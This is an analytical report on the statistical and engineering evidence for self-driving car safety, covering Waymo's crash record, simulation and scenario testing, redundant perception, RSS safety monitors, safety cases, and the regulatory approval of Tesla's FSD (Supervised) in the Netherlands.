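Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. Figures from IIHS, the American insurers' research institute, allow a rough comparison. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) counts 4,895 involvements of human drivers in fatal crashes on non-freeway roads in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They drove about 222 billion miles on those roads, so the rate was 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

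Waymo's cars were involved in two fatal crashes in that period. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo car, and killed a person in another vehicle. Bigad Shaban of NBC Bay Area reported that this was the first fatal collision in the United States to involve a car with nobody in the driver's seat.

In the second crash, in Tempe, a motorcycle hit a Waymo car from behind while the car was slowing for a right turn and yielding to a pedestrian, according to the company's account in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The motorcyclist fell into the road, where another car struck them. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025) reports that the driver of that car fled.

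A third death happened after the comparison period and outside its five areas. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that in August 2026 an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him about 30 feet into the side of an empty Waymo car, which had already slowed to about 5 mph. Westword, a Denver newspaper, reported that month that Waymo cars had been involved in three fatal collisions and were not considered at fault in any of them. The count may have risen since then. On 16 November, a speeding car hit a stopped Waymo car in Phoenix and left one person with life-threatening injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*.

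With six fatal crashes expected, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. That suggests Waymo is safer, but the evidence falls just short of the usual 95% standard. The 95% confidence interval for Waymo's fatal crash rate runs from 96% below the human rate to about 20% above it.

A small change in the baseline would change the conclusion. If Waymo's streets are more dangerous than the average for these cities and the expected number is seven, the 6% drops to 3%. But the fall in the national death rate since the IIHS baseline period, 2021 to 2024, would lower the expected number.

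If Waymo really halves the rate of fatal crashes, it would need roughly 900 million miles for an 80% chance of proving an improvement. At its current pace of about 4 million miles a week, that would take another three years.

Counting only crashes that a Waymo car started gives a somewhat stronger result, because nobody is known to have died in one. The zero-failure bound for such crashes is 3 divided by 271.3 million miles, or 1.1 per 100 million miles. That is about the national rate of fatal crashes, nearly all of which some road user must have started. Waymo has therefore driven just about far enough to support a claim that its cars start no more fatal crashes per mile than the average American driver. This claim relies on judgements about who started each crash, often based on Waymo's own account, and on a measure chosen after the results were known. The mileage also combines many versions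 of the software.

### From fewer injuries to fewer deaths

Since deaths are so rare, it is tempting to infer them from injuries. The rate of fatal crashes is a product:

fatal crashes per mile = injury crashes per mile × share of injury crashes that are fatal

Waymo's rate of injury crashes is 18% of the human rate. If its injury crashes were fatal as often as those of human drivers, its rate of fatal crashes would also be 18% of the human rate. Its fatal crash rate would equal the human rate only if its injury crashes were 5.6 times as likely to be fatal.

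Good evidence shows that driverless cars have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the crash types of driverless cars from all operators with a national sample of human crashes. Among driverless cars, the share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half the human share, and the share involving a single vehicle was roughly a fifth to a half of the human share. Driverless cars rear-ended another vehicle only about 12 times for every 100 times they were rear-ended. The study gives no crash rates.

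Much of this difference should favour Waymo. The company says that speeding, impaired or distracted driving, and unbelted passengers are the leading factors in fatal crashes, and that it designed its system to reduce or remove them. Serious crashes make up 1.6% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 5.7% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers.

The few deaths so far don't show the same advantage. There have been two fatal crashes. If deaths had fallen by 95%, like serious crashes, the expected number would be 0.3, and the chance of two or more would be about 4%. With a reduction of 82%, the expected number would be 1.1, and two would not be surprising. The 95% figure should therefore not be applied to deaths. One likely reason deaths don't show the same advantage is that both followed mistakes by other road users. When a car is standing still or slowing for a pedestrian, even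 good software can do little to prevent someone from hitting it from behind.

Waymo also points to a simulation study in which it reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The results are useful evidence that the software avoids the crashes people cause, but reconstructing human crashes cannot reveal those that only a learned system would cause.

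A low injury rate can also hide a rare fatal error. If such an error caused one death every 300 million miles on average, a fleet would have about a 40% chance of driving 271.3 million miles without a death from it. If it caused one every 50 million miles, which would cancel most of the safety benefit, that chance would be only 0.4%. Waymo's record therefore makes a fatal error that frequent unlikely, but it is only weak evidence against one that is several times rarer.

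Empty cars also make injury rates harder to compare. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo cars in police-reportable crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes cause an injury. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which airbags deployed fell as much as injury crashes did. This is a good answer for the crash rate, but it doesn't show how many people would die if the cars were full. All three fatal crashes so far involved an empty Waymo car.

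### Checks from outside the company

Quartz reports that critics want more independent evaluations because much of the data comes from Waymo or from studies with its partners. The IIHS study is the most independent one available. Its researchers read the operators' accounts of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, so they did not need to estimate how many human crashes go unreported.

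Waymo's vehicles had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers, with a 95% range of 60% to 75%. Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent. The rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix, only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 3% higher in Austin, where there were just two crashes. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was slightly higher than the human rate, but with only three cases, the true rate could be less than half the human rate or more than three times it.

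IIHS also used a much lower human baseline than Waymo, with 1.27 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco compared with Waymo's 6.71. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, because IIHS used the whole urban area and Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive most.

Waymo's approach suits its actual routes better, but it makes the result depend on a model that Waymo chose. A stricter comparison uses IIHS's unadjusted human average of 1.49 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 is still 55% lower, even though its count includes minor injuries that a human driver might never report. With Waymo's street adjustment but without its correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would be 74%. The baseline affects the size of the reduction, but all of these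 comparisons show fewer injury crashes for Waymo.

The check is not fully independent, because IIHS relied on the operators' crash reports and Waymo's own mileage figures. Waymo would have to have overstated its mileage more than fivefold to cancel an 82% reduction. Bias in the reports is harder to rule out. Jang ran a language model on the same kind of written accounts and compared its output with the coded data that operators also file. The coded data showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model's output agreed in only seven of them. Human readers may identify more of these crashes, but they rely on the same wording.

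Insurance claims provide another check. The reinsurer Swiss Re compared claims that other people made against Waymo with claims against human drivers from the same areas. A first study, over 3.8 million miles, found 76% fewer claims for property damage and none for injuries. A second, over 25.3 million miles, found nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, which was 88% and 92% fewer than for human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports the second study's results.

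Insurance claims don't depend on whether anyone called the police, so they avoid one of the main weaknesses of crash data. They also reflect who was responsible, because a driver who runs into a stopped Waymo car will rarely have a valid claim. But Swiss Re worked with Waymo on the studies, and there were only two injury claims, compared with about 25 expected at the human rate. With so few claims, the true reduction could be from about 71% to 99%.

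Swiss Re also accounted for vehicle age, which distorts Tesla's comparison with the average US car. Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims when compared only with cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

No comparable study accounts for drunk or distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that a lower crash rate than the average driver's does not make a system "safe", because that average includes impaired, distracted and aggressive driving. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover. That is a fair reason to use the average, but the data still do not show how Waymo compares with a careful driver, the comparison many passengers would care about.

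Neither Waymo nor its critics can yet say how far the results apply elsewhere. In September 2025, Waymo (2025) left Atlanta and Mountain View out of its comparison because the company's cars had driven too few miles there. Atlanta has since shown a large reduction in injuries, which supports the idea that the system's performance carries over to a new city. The absence of serious crashes in Atlanta adds little evidence, because a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had a 15% chance of having none. All five areas have little snow, and none of the results apply to freeways, where Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed lanes in 2026.

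### When the evidence arrived

In 2020, the first year of its public driverless service, Waymo drove 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix, according to Teoh and colleagues. At the current Phoenix baseline, human drivers would have had 0.14 injury crashes over that distance, so even a record with no injury crashes would have been almost no evidence of safety. The first journal article comparing Waymo's crashes with human crash data appeared in 2024 and covered 7.1 million miles. Waymo's mileage therefore could not have justified its decision to remove the safety driver.

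Waymo says it judges whether a software release is ready using its safety framework and safety case, a structured argument based on several kinds of evidence. It says it then uses the crash data afterwards to check those judgements.

Waymo's fleet now drives 4 million miles a week and has about three injury crashes in that time, compared with about 15 at the human rate. If a bad release raised the injury rate to the human level, Waymo could notice within a week or two. But if the release raised only the rate of fatal crashes to the human level, the fleet would drive for an average of 11 weeks before its first fatal crash.

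## Evidence that has to come from outside the road

Waymo removed its safety drivers long before it had driven enough miles to support any conclusion about deaths. A developer in that position needs evidence that doesn't depend on counting crashes on the road. It can simulate dangerous events more often than they occur in traffic, test the car on a catalogue of scenarios, build perception from independent channels, and use a simple monitor to check the learned planner. Each method relies on an assumption in place of some of the miles the developer hasn't driven.

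### Simulation with accelerated sampling

A simulator can run continuously without endangering anyone, but if it copies normal traffic, nearly all of the simulated driving is uneventful. Importance sampling makes dangerous events common in the simulation and then corrects the result for how rare they are on the road.

Let x describe one encounter, such as the gap and speed at which another car cuts in. On real roads it occurs with probability f(x), and in the simulator with a different probability, f*(x). I(x) is 1 if the simulated car crashes and 0 if it doesn't. After N simulated encounters, the estimate for real roads is:

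P(crash) ≈ (1/N) × Σ I(xₙ) × f(xₙ) / f*(xₙ)

Suppose one cut-in in 100,000 is dangerously tight, and the car crashes in half of the tight ones and no others. Its true crash probability is then 5 in a million per cut-in. In the simulator, engineers make half of the cut-ins tight, so they weight each crash by (1/100,000) / (1/2), or 1/50,000. A thousand runs produce about 250 crashes, and (250 × 1/50,000) / 1,000 again gives 5 in a million. The margin of error is about 11% of the estimate. Achieving the same precision with tight cut-ins at their natural rate would take about 67 million runs.

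The method needs a good estimate of f. If tight cut-ins are really five times as common as the engineers believe, the result is five times too low, and more runs will not reveal the error. In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2017) estimated f from 403,581 lane changes recorded by 98 cars over about 2 million miles in Michigan. They reported that their method sped up the evaluation of a collision-avoidance system by almost four orders of magnitude. They warned that a single curve fitted to all the data follows ordinary driving and can be badly wrong about rare events, so they fitted separate curves to different parts of the range.

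Separate curves cannot make up for events missing from the data. By the zero-failure bound, a kind of cut-in that happens once every 670,000 miles could be missing from 2 million miles of records. Human drivers have police-reported crashes more often than that, so the part of f that matters most for deaths is largely an extrapolation.

*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to whole traffic scenes. The simulator learns normal traffic from recorded driving and adds rare misbehaviour, such as a pedestrian running across the road against a red light. Each kind of misbehaviour has a condition that triggers it and a probability calibrated to crash statistics. A learned controller then raises the probability of dangerous events for the car under test. Sun and colleagues put the speed-up at 1,000 to 100,000 times. At that rate, measuring a human-level crash rate to within 20%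 would take between 510 and 51,000 simulated miles instead of 51 million miles.

They tested the planner of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 episodes. It crashed 0.00416 times per mile, or once every 240 miles, which they estimate is about 2,000 times the human rate. Their human figure, one crash per 538,000 miles, is close to the national rate of police-reported crashes, so the comparison overstates the gap if the simulator also counts minor contacts. The planner crashes so often that ordinary simulation would produce about a hundred crashes in 24,000 miles, so the method's speed-up only becomes important for much safer cars.

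The Autoware planner also received the exact positions of all surrounding objects and the state of the traffic lights. The crash rate therefore does not reflect perception errors, which are the main concern with many learned driving functions.

Engineers need simulated sensor data to test an end-to-end network in simulation, and learned world models can generate it. GAIA-1, from the British company Wayve, produces driving video from earlier video, text and the car's actions. Similar models also take detailed maps and the positions of objects as input. Sun and colleagues judged in 2025 that the output of these models looked realistic but often got the behaviour of other road users and the physics of vehicles wrong. The errors grew with the length of the simulation, so the models were suitable only for short scenes. Because the models learn from recorded driving, they also have little basis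 for simulating situations missing from the recordings.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye argue in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the car. They imagine a simulator that predicts the accident rate of one version of the car almost perfectly. An update then makes the car do something odd once in 100 million decisions, which confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator misses the crash because, although it was accurate for the old version, it has no model of how people react to the new manoeuvre.

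This objection is strongest against using simulation to prove that a crash rate is low. It matters much less when engineers use simulation to find faults, because they can check a simulated crash on a test track. In one TeraSim run, another car cut in and the Autoware car braked to a stop. The Autoware car was slow to set off again, and a third car hit it from behind. Engineers can judge whether that hesitation is a real weakness without knowing how often the sequence occurs.

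### Scenario testing

Developers usually build a scenario catalogue from police crash reports, recorded drives and expert analysis of what could go wrong. They describe a type of situation in words, such as "a car cuts in on a motorway". Then they choose which quantities to vary, such as speed, gap and road surface, and set a range for each. Picking one value from each range produces a test that can run in a simulator or on a track. Six quantities with ten values each give a million versions of a single cut-in scenario.

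Because nobody can run every version of every scenario, developers test a sample. If 3,000 randomly chosen versions all pass, the zero-failure bound puts the failure rate below one in a thousand at 95% confidence. If the situation comes up once every 10,000 miles, this limits crashes of that type to one per 10 million miles. With 300,000 passes, the limit would be one per billion miles, which would take 3 billion miles to establish on the road. These limits hold if the test conditions are realistic and the sample matches the frequencies found in traffic.

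But the limit applies only to that scenario. For the car as a whole, the rate of failures is:

failures per mile = Σ sᵢ × qᵢ + u × q

Here sᵢ is how often the car meets listed scenario i, and qᵢ is the probability that it fails there. The car meets situations outside the catalogue u times per mile and fails in a share q of them. A perfect test result can bring the sum close to zero, but it doesn't change u × q. If the car meets an unlisted situation once every million miles, and one in a hundred of them ends in a death, the car causes one death per 100 million miles even with a perfect test score. That is close to the American average.

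A longer catalogue reduces u, but the number of possible combinations of scenarios grows much faster than the catalogue. The Autoware crash came from two familiar events in succession, a sudden cut-in and a following driver who reacted too late. Changan's 185 scenario categories would form about 34,000 ordered pairs.

Another difficulty, raised by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, is that developers can fit a system to the test. This is easy with a learned function, because its developer can add every failed scenario to the training data until the car passes. An assessor can counter this by keeping some versions of the scenarios secret. Passing them would show that the car has learned more than the published versions, but not how it would handle types of situation that neither the developer nor the assessor thought of.

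This approach replaces road miles with the assumption that the catalogue contains nearly all the situations in which the car could kill someone. Engineers can partly test that assumption by sorting a fleet's surprises into listed and unlisted types and using the Good-Turing method to estimate the probability that the next surprise will be of a new type.

### Redundant perception

A second perception channel can catch what the first one misses, as in Mobileye's two-system design. Suppose a car has one channel that uses cameras and another that uses lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, and the car brakes if either channel detects an obstacle. If each channel misses an obstacle in one mile out of 10,000, and the misses are independent, both fail in the same mile once in 100 million miles on average.

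The required test distance falls even more sharply. Showing directly that the pair fails at most once in 100 million miles takes 300 million miles without a joint failure. If the channels fail independently, it is enough to show that each fails at most once in 10,000 miles. That takes about 37,000 miles without a failure per channel, because each needs 97.5% confidence for 95% overall.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose a majority vote among three subsystems, which also guards against false alarms. If each subsystem has a probability p of a dangerous miss and the same probability of a dangerous false alarm, the probability that the vote is wrong is at most 6cp². The factor c is 1 if errors are independent and larger if they tend to coincide. To reach Mobileye's target rate of one such error per billion hours, the developer would need about 100,000 hours of recorded driving, or 3 million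 miles instead of 30 billion. The developer could reuse the recordings after a software update.

The researchers give plausible physical reasons why c should be small, but they do not measure it. Bad weather affects cameras but hardly affects radar, which instead has trouble with irrelevant metal objects. Fog degrades both cameras and lidar, but the researchers expect cameras to miss objects and lidar to report objects that aren't there.

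Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, worked out what happens when errors coincide. If two channels fail with the same small probability p, and their failures have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both fail is approximately:

p(both) ≈ ρp + p²

A correlation of 0 means the failures are unrelated, and 1 means they always coincide. When p is very small, even a slight correlation makes ρp much larger than p². The table applies the formula to the example above.

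| Correlation between failures | Distance between joint failures, if each channel fails once in 10,000 miles | Failure-free test miles per channel to show one joint failure per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million miles | 37,000 |
| 0.01 | 990,000 miles | 3.7 million |
| 0.1 | 100,000 miles | 37 million |
| 0.5 | 20,000 miles | 184 million |

Gottschalk and colleagues also calculated the cost of testing perception directly. For a car ten times safer than German drivers, with half of the accepted risk set aside for perception, people would have to label at least 1.5 trillion images, at a cost of more than €1 trillion. Two independent channels would reduce the number of images to 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 between them would raise it to 37 billion.

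They then measured correlations between networks on simple tasks, such as recognising handwritten letters. Two networks with the same training data had a correlation of 0.71. Using separate training data lowered it to 0.58, while using a different network design made almost no difference. When both networks were confident, their errors coincided almost perfectly, partly because two confident networks usually agree. Networks that saw a digit from different angles, a crude stand-in for different sensors, had an average correlation of about 0.25. The researchers could also train networks to make different errors, but training them too strongly to differ made them less accurate.

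A newer measurement uses real driving data. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector over the same scenes and recorded which objects each one found. These are their results for 187,544 objects in nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, with the joint misses that independence would predict:

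| Objects | Missed by camera | Missed by lidar | Missed by both | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% |
| Pedestrians | 57.9% | 50.8% | 37.1% | 29.4% |
| Within 10 metres | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |

The figures imply a correlation of about 0.40 for all objects and about 0.16 for objects within 10 metres. Distance explains part of the difference, because faraway objects are hard for both sensors.

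These miss rates are far too high to represent a finished car. Cao and colleagues scored each image separately, whereas a car sees an approaching object many times. Their count also includes distant and hidden objects that may not matter to the driving. The correlation could therefore be quite different for the rare misses that kill people. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that sensors miss objects independently just because they use different physics.

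A fault in a shared clock or calibration routine can disable two sensor channels at once, even if the sensors work on different physical principles. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists software faults that freeze or delay data before the car combines it, and calibration faults that shift the apparent position of objects while every sensor seems healthy.

Gottschalk and colleagues found that proving the correlation between the channels' failures is low enough takes about as much data as testing the pair directly. Redundancy still makes a car safer, since the second channel catches many of the first one's errors. But it reduces the data needed to prove the car is safe only if there are other grounds for believing that the channels seldom fail together.

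### Monitors and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Engineers can place a simple monitor between a learned planner and the brakes instead of proving that the planner never chooses a dangerous action. The monitor overrides any proposed action that breaks a safety rule. Similarly, the Boeing 777 flies with a complex controller, and a simpler one based on the older 747 keeps the plane within known limits.

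The monitor must be small because verifying software takes so much work that nobody could do it for a planner with millions of learned weights. Jackson and colleagues cite an operating system kernel of about 10,000 lines of code that took 200,000 lines of proof and 25 to 30 person-years to verify.

Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) provides rules for such a monitor. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start from five principles of careful driving:

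1. Stay far enough behind the car ahead to avoid running into it.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when changing lanes.
3. Don't insist on the right of way when another driver fails to yield.
4. Drive more cautiously where something may be hidden from view.
5. Prevent any crash that can be prevented without causing a different one.

They turn each into mathematics. For following another car, the smallest safe distance is:

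d = v₁t + ½at² + (v₁ + at)² / 2b₁ − v₂² / 2b₂

The rear car drives at v₁ and the front car at v₂. The formula assumes the worst case within set limits. The front car brakes at b₂, the hardest braking the rule allows for. The rear car takes t seconds to respond, might accelerate at a during that time, and then brakes at b₁, its guaranteed minimum braking. If the result is negative, any distance is safe.

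For example, suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 6 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². The four terms are 15, 0.25, 80.1 and 56.3 metres, and subtracting the last from the sum of the first three gives a safe distance of about 39 metres. If the distance falls below that, the rear car must start braking within half a second and continue until the distance is safe again or it has stopped.

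Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always responds this way will never hit the car ahead if that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b₂. They extend the rules to junctions, pedestrians and hidden objects, and prove that no collisions would occur if all road users followed them. The proof doesn't depend on how the planner works, so it still holds after retraining.

The guarantee covers only crashes the car would be responsible for. A car in heavy traffic cannot stop others from driving into it, and both fatal crashes in Waymo's comparison period involved another vehicle hitting a Waymo car or a line of waiting cars. A developer who wants to predict deaths still has to count such crashes.

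The guarantee also depends on the chosen limits. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe distance in the example rises from 39 to 50 metres. If the rule assumed that the front car could stop instantly, the distance would be 95 metres, and other drivers would constantly move into the gap. On a wet road where the rear car can brake at only 4 m/s², the safe distance would be 79 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the limits, because the choice trades safety against the flow of traffic.

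The most important assumption is that the monitor has an accurate position for every object. If the perception network misses a pedestrian, the rule detects no conflict and lets the car continue. The Tempe crash shows how this could happen even with an object the system has detected. Uber's software kept discarding Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions, so a rule that relied on its output could not have reliably estimated her movement towards the car's lane.

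Jackson and colleagues argue that a conventional monitor cannot be simple enough to verify while also avoiding needless braking and catching most real dangers. If a simple monitor brakes when more than 10% of the lidar readings ahead come from something close, it will miss a motorcycle that fills less than 10% of the view, but a lower threshold could make the car brake for snowflakes. Telling a motorcycle from snowflakes requires complex perception, which nobody can fully verify. They think RSS can avoid needless braking and catch most dangers, but is unlikely to be verifiable because it relies on the car's whole perception system.

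Their own design avoids this, because the main software has to supply the lidar readings that show a clear road. The monitor only checks that the readings are genuine, dense enough and far enough away. A learned network can help choose the readings but cannot invent them, because each sensor signs its data. Showing that the road ahead is empty therefore depends much less on learned perception. The sensors and brakes still have to work, and it is harder to find equally direct evidence that a pedestrian on the pavement will stay there.

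### Safety cases

A safety case combines these kinds of evidence with road data. It starts from a claim, such as "this robotaxi is acceptably safe in Phoenix", and divides it into smaller claims about perception, planning, hardware, remote staff and so on. Each smaller claim needs evidence and an argument that the evidence is sufficient. Jackson and colleagues compare this to how engineers justify a new skyscraper, which they cannot test to destruction. British nuclear power plants have long needed safety cases.

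Uncertainty accumulates as the claims combine. If an assessor is 95% confident in each of four claims, the confidence that all four are true may be as low as 80%. Suppose the four claims together imply that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers. Starting from 80% confidence in that, conservative Bayesian inference would still require 144 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers.

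A fleet can use road data to reduce that remaining doubt and to test the assumptions behind the other evidence. It can often test them long before it has driven enough miles to support any conclusion about deaths.

| Evidence | Assumption in place of miles | What a fleet can check |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerated simulation | Simulated traffic and sensors match reality, including in rare events | Whether near misses and minor crashes occur as often as the simulator predicts |
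| Scenario tests | The catalogue contains nearly all deadly situations | How often cars meet an unlisted situation |
| Redundant perception | Channels seldom fail together | How often one channel misses what the other finds |
| RSS monitor | Perception is correct and braking stays within the limits | How often other cars brake harder than the rule allows for |

The check on redundant perception is the weakest. If both channels miss an object and the car passes it without contact, the log may contain no sign of the error.

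Two documents guide developers in writing such cases. UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, covers whole vehicles that drive without human supervision. Koopman led the drafting. The standard lists hazards and common mistakes that a safety case has to address, and calls for independent assessment. It also requires measurements during operation, called safety performance indicators, that would show if a claim in the case was false. It doesn't prescribe a number of test miles or a maximum crash rate.

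ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the learned components of road vehicles. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for each component, show that the training and test data suit those requirements, and keep monitoring the component after release. For a pedestrian detector, they might have to show that the data include enough construction workers in high-visibility vests. The document supplements ISO 26262, which covers component failures, and ISO 21448, which covers functions that perform inadequately even when no component has failed. It likewise leaves developers to argue for the failure rate they consider acceptable.

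This freedom is also the main weakness of safety cases. The developer writes the argument, chooses the evidence and wants to release the product. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. Jackson and colleagues concede that a safety case lacks the scientific basis of statistical testing, because its strength depends on how well it convinces experts.

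In 2006, a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case, completed shortly before the accident, should have identified the danger. Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, in effect using that record as a substitute for the analysis.

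Defenders of safety cases reply that a good case has to include a search for its own errors. The researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby ask safety case writers to look for "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false even though the evidence for it is true. For redundant perception, a defeater could be a calibration fault that shifts both channels. The writers must then rule it out or openly accept it as a remaining risk. This addresses Leveson's concern, although people who want to finish a project may not search thoroughly.

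Independent assessors can examine a safety case more closely, but only if they are willing to reject it. QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, and the Nimrod Review criticised the company for approving inadequate work.

Safety performance indicators offer better protection because they do not depend on anyone's opinion of the argument. If a safety case claims that a car stays stopped for school buses, the developer can state in advance how many violations per 100,000 encounters would disprove the claim. Such an indicator could have exposed the problem with Waymo's cars in Austin early, but only if someone had included school buses in the safety case and arranged to count the violations.

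## What approval authorities accept as proof

Authorities judge the evidence for a driving function at different times. In the European Union and China, an authority must approve a type of car before customers can buy it. In the United States, makers certify their own cars, and NHTSA investigates or seeks a recall if a problem appears later.

| | Before sale | After sale | Where mileage enters |
|---|---|---|---|
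| European Union | A national authority tests and approves the type | The maker reports to the authority, which can impose measures | As one part of the application, and again in the reports |
| China | The industry ministry approves the model | The maker files software updates, and authorities can order recalls | In the maker's own testing and in supervised pilots |
| United States | The maker certifies its own cars | NHTSA investigates and seeks recalls | In the maker's public claims, and in judging how common a fault is |

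No American federal standard specifies how well a car must steer itself through traffic, so a manufacturer can release a new version of a supervised system to its customers without prior approval. NHTSA's main source of information is its 2021 Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes if Level 2 driver assistance or an automated driving system was active within 30 seconds of the impact. For driver assistance, companies must report serious crashes, such as those involving a death or an airbag deployment, while operators of automated systems must also report many minor collisions. The order does not require companies to report mileage, so NHTSA can spot patterns, such as crashes in sun glare, but needs mileage data from another source to calculate a crash rate.

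China tightened its rules for driver assistance in 2025, after a crash in March killed three people in a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance shortly before. Carmakers must file software updates with the authorities before releasing them, and may not advertise assistance as autonomous driving. In September the industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, which it planned to apply from 2027. The draft includes track tests, road tests and requirements for driver monitoring. The Level 3 permits are a separate programme.

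### The UN regulations

The EU and many countries outside it, though not the United States, base their approvals on shared UN regulations. Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 systems. It limits what such a system may do, such as how sharply it may steer through a bend, and specifies when it must warn an inattentive driver. The approval authority also examines the maker's safety processes and tests the car on a track and on public roads. After approval, the maker must report on how the system performs in use.

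A separate UN regulation is meant to cover automated driving systems. An agenda from UNECE, the UN body that hosts the negotiations, lists a mid-2026 deadline for the drafting group. EVXL's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) Set for Netherlands Approval on April 10* (2026) reports that the draft, approved in January 2026, replaces detailed hardware requirements with a safety case. Under the draft, the authority audits the safety case and the maker's safety management, tests a sample of the claims on tracks and roads, and monitors the cars in service. A new UN regulation takes effect no sooner than six months after the UN notifies the participating countries, so even a text adopted in June 2026 could hardly have applied before the end of the year.

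EVXL seems to be mistaken in saying that this draft made the Dutch approval of Tesla's system possible, because the system is Level 2 and its approval is based on Regulation 171 and an exemption from parts of it.

Few such rules set a minimum distance. The exemption route has none, and Regulation 171 mainly sets requirements for particular functions, so the authority decides how much driving is enough. In California, however, the Department of Motor Vehicles proposed in 2025 that makers of automated cars complete 50,000 test miles before moving to the next permit. By the zero-failure bound, driving that distance without a crash shows only that crashes happen less than once in about 17,000 miles, while American drivers have one police-reported crash every 530,000 miles. A 50,000-mile test can therefore reveal that a system is plainly unready, but it can't show that a car is as safe as a human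 driver.

### Article 39 and the Dutch approval

RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's FSD (Supervised) on 10 April 2026. The system did not meet all of Regulation 171, so Tesla used Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law, which provides exemptions for new technology. Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026), in *ADAS L2 developments*, a presentation by two RDW officials, set out its conditions:

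1. The maker explains why the technology is incompatible with the existing rules.
2. It describes the effects on safety and the environment, and the measures that keep both at least at the level the rules would have ensured.
3. It presents test results that prove the second point.

Gouweleeuw and Mostert gave two reasons why an end-to-end network may fail to comply. Engineers sometimes cannot hold it to a specific limit in real traffic, and tests for conventional systems rely on the car repeating its behaviour. Tesla likewise argued that its network chooses a path by "continuous probabilistic optimization", which does not fit rules written for deterministic software.

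Tesla asked for five exemptions. Two would let the car start manoeuvres such as lane changes by itself and omit requests to hold the wheel, on highways and on other roads, as long as a camera can watch the driver. A third would let it start a manoeuvre even if the driver is distracted. The other two concern stronger sideways acceleration and driving above the detected speed limit to match traffic.

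The request about distracted drivers is the hardest to reconcile with a system that depends on the driver's supervision. To support the request, Tesla reported that only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes in North America came within seven seconds of a warning to the driver. That is still about 13 million, and the figure comes from the North American version of the driver monitoring.

RDW spent more than 18 months on the case. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes over 1,000 test runs by RDW, more than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, and data from 1.8 million km of driving in Europe. RDW's data experts also reviewed Tesla's statistics. The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026) reports more than 400 individual compliance requirements. Mileage was thus a small part of the evidence,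 which consisted mostly of audits and tests.

RDW first called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". By June it said "at least as safe", which is closer to what Article 39 requires. Both times it cited strict driver monitoring as the reason. The approval therefore covers the car and an attentive driver together, judged against other assistance systems, and provides little evidence of how the software would drive alone.

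RDW also attached conditions that address some weaknesses of a mileage record. Tesla has to report monthly instead of yearly, and the process includes an assessment of how software updates affect the exemptions.

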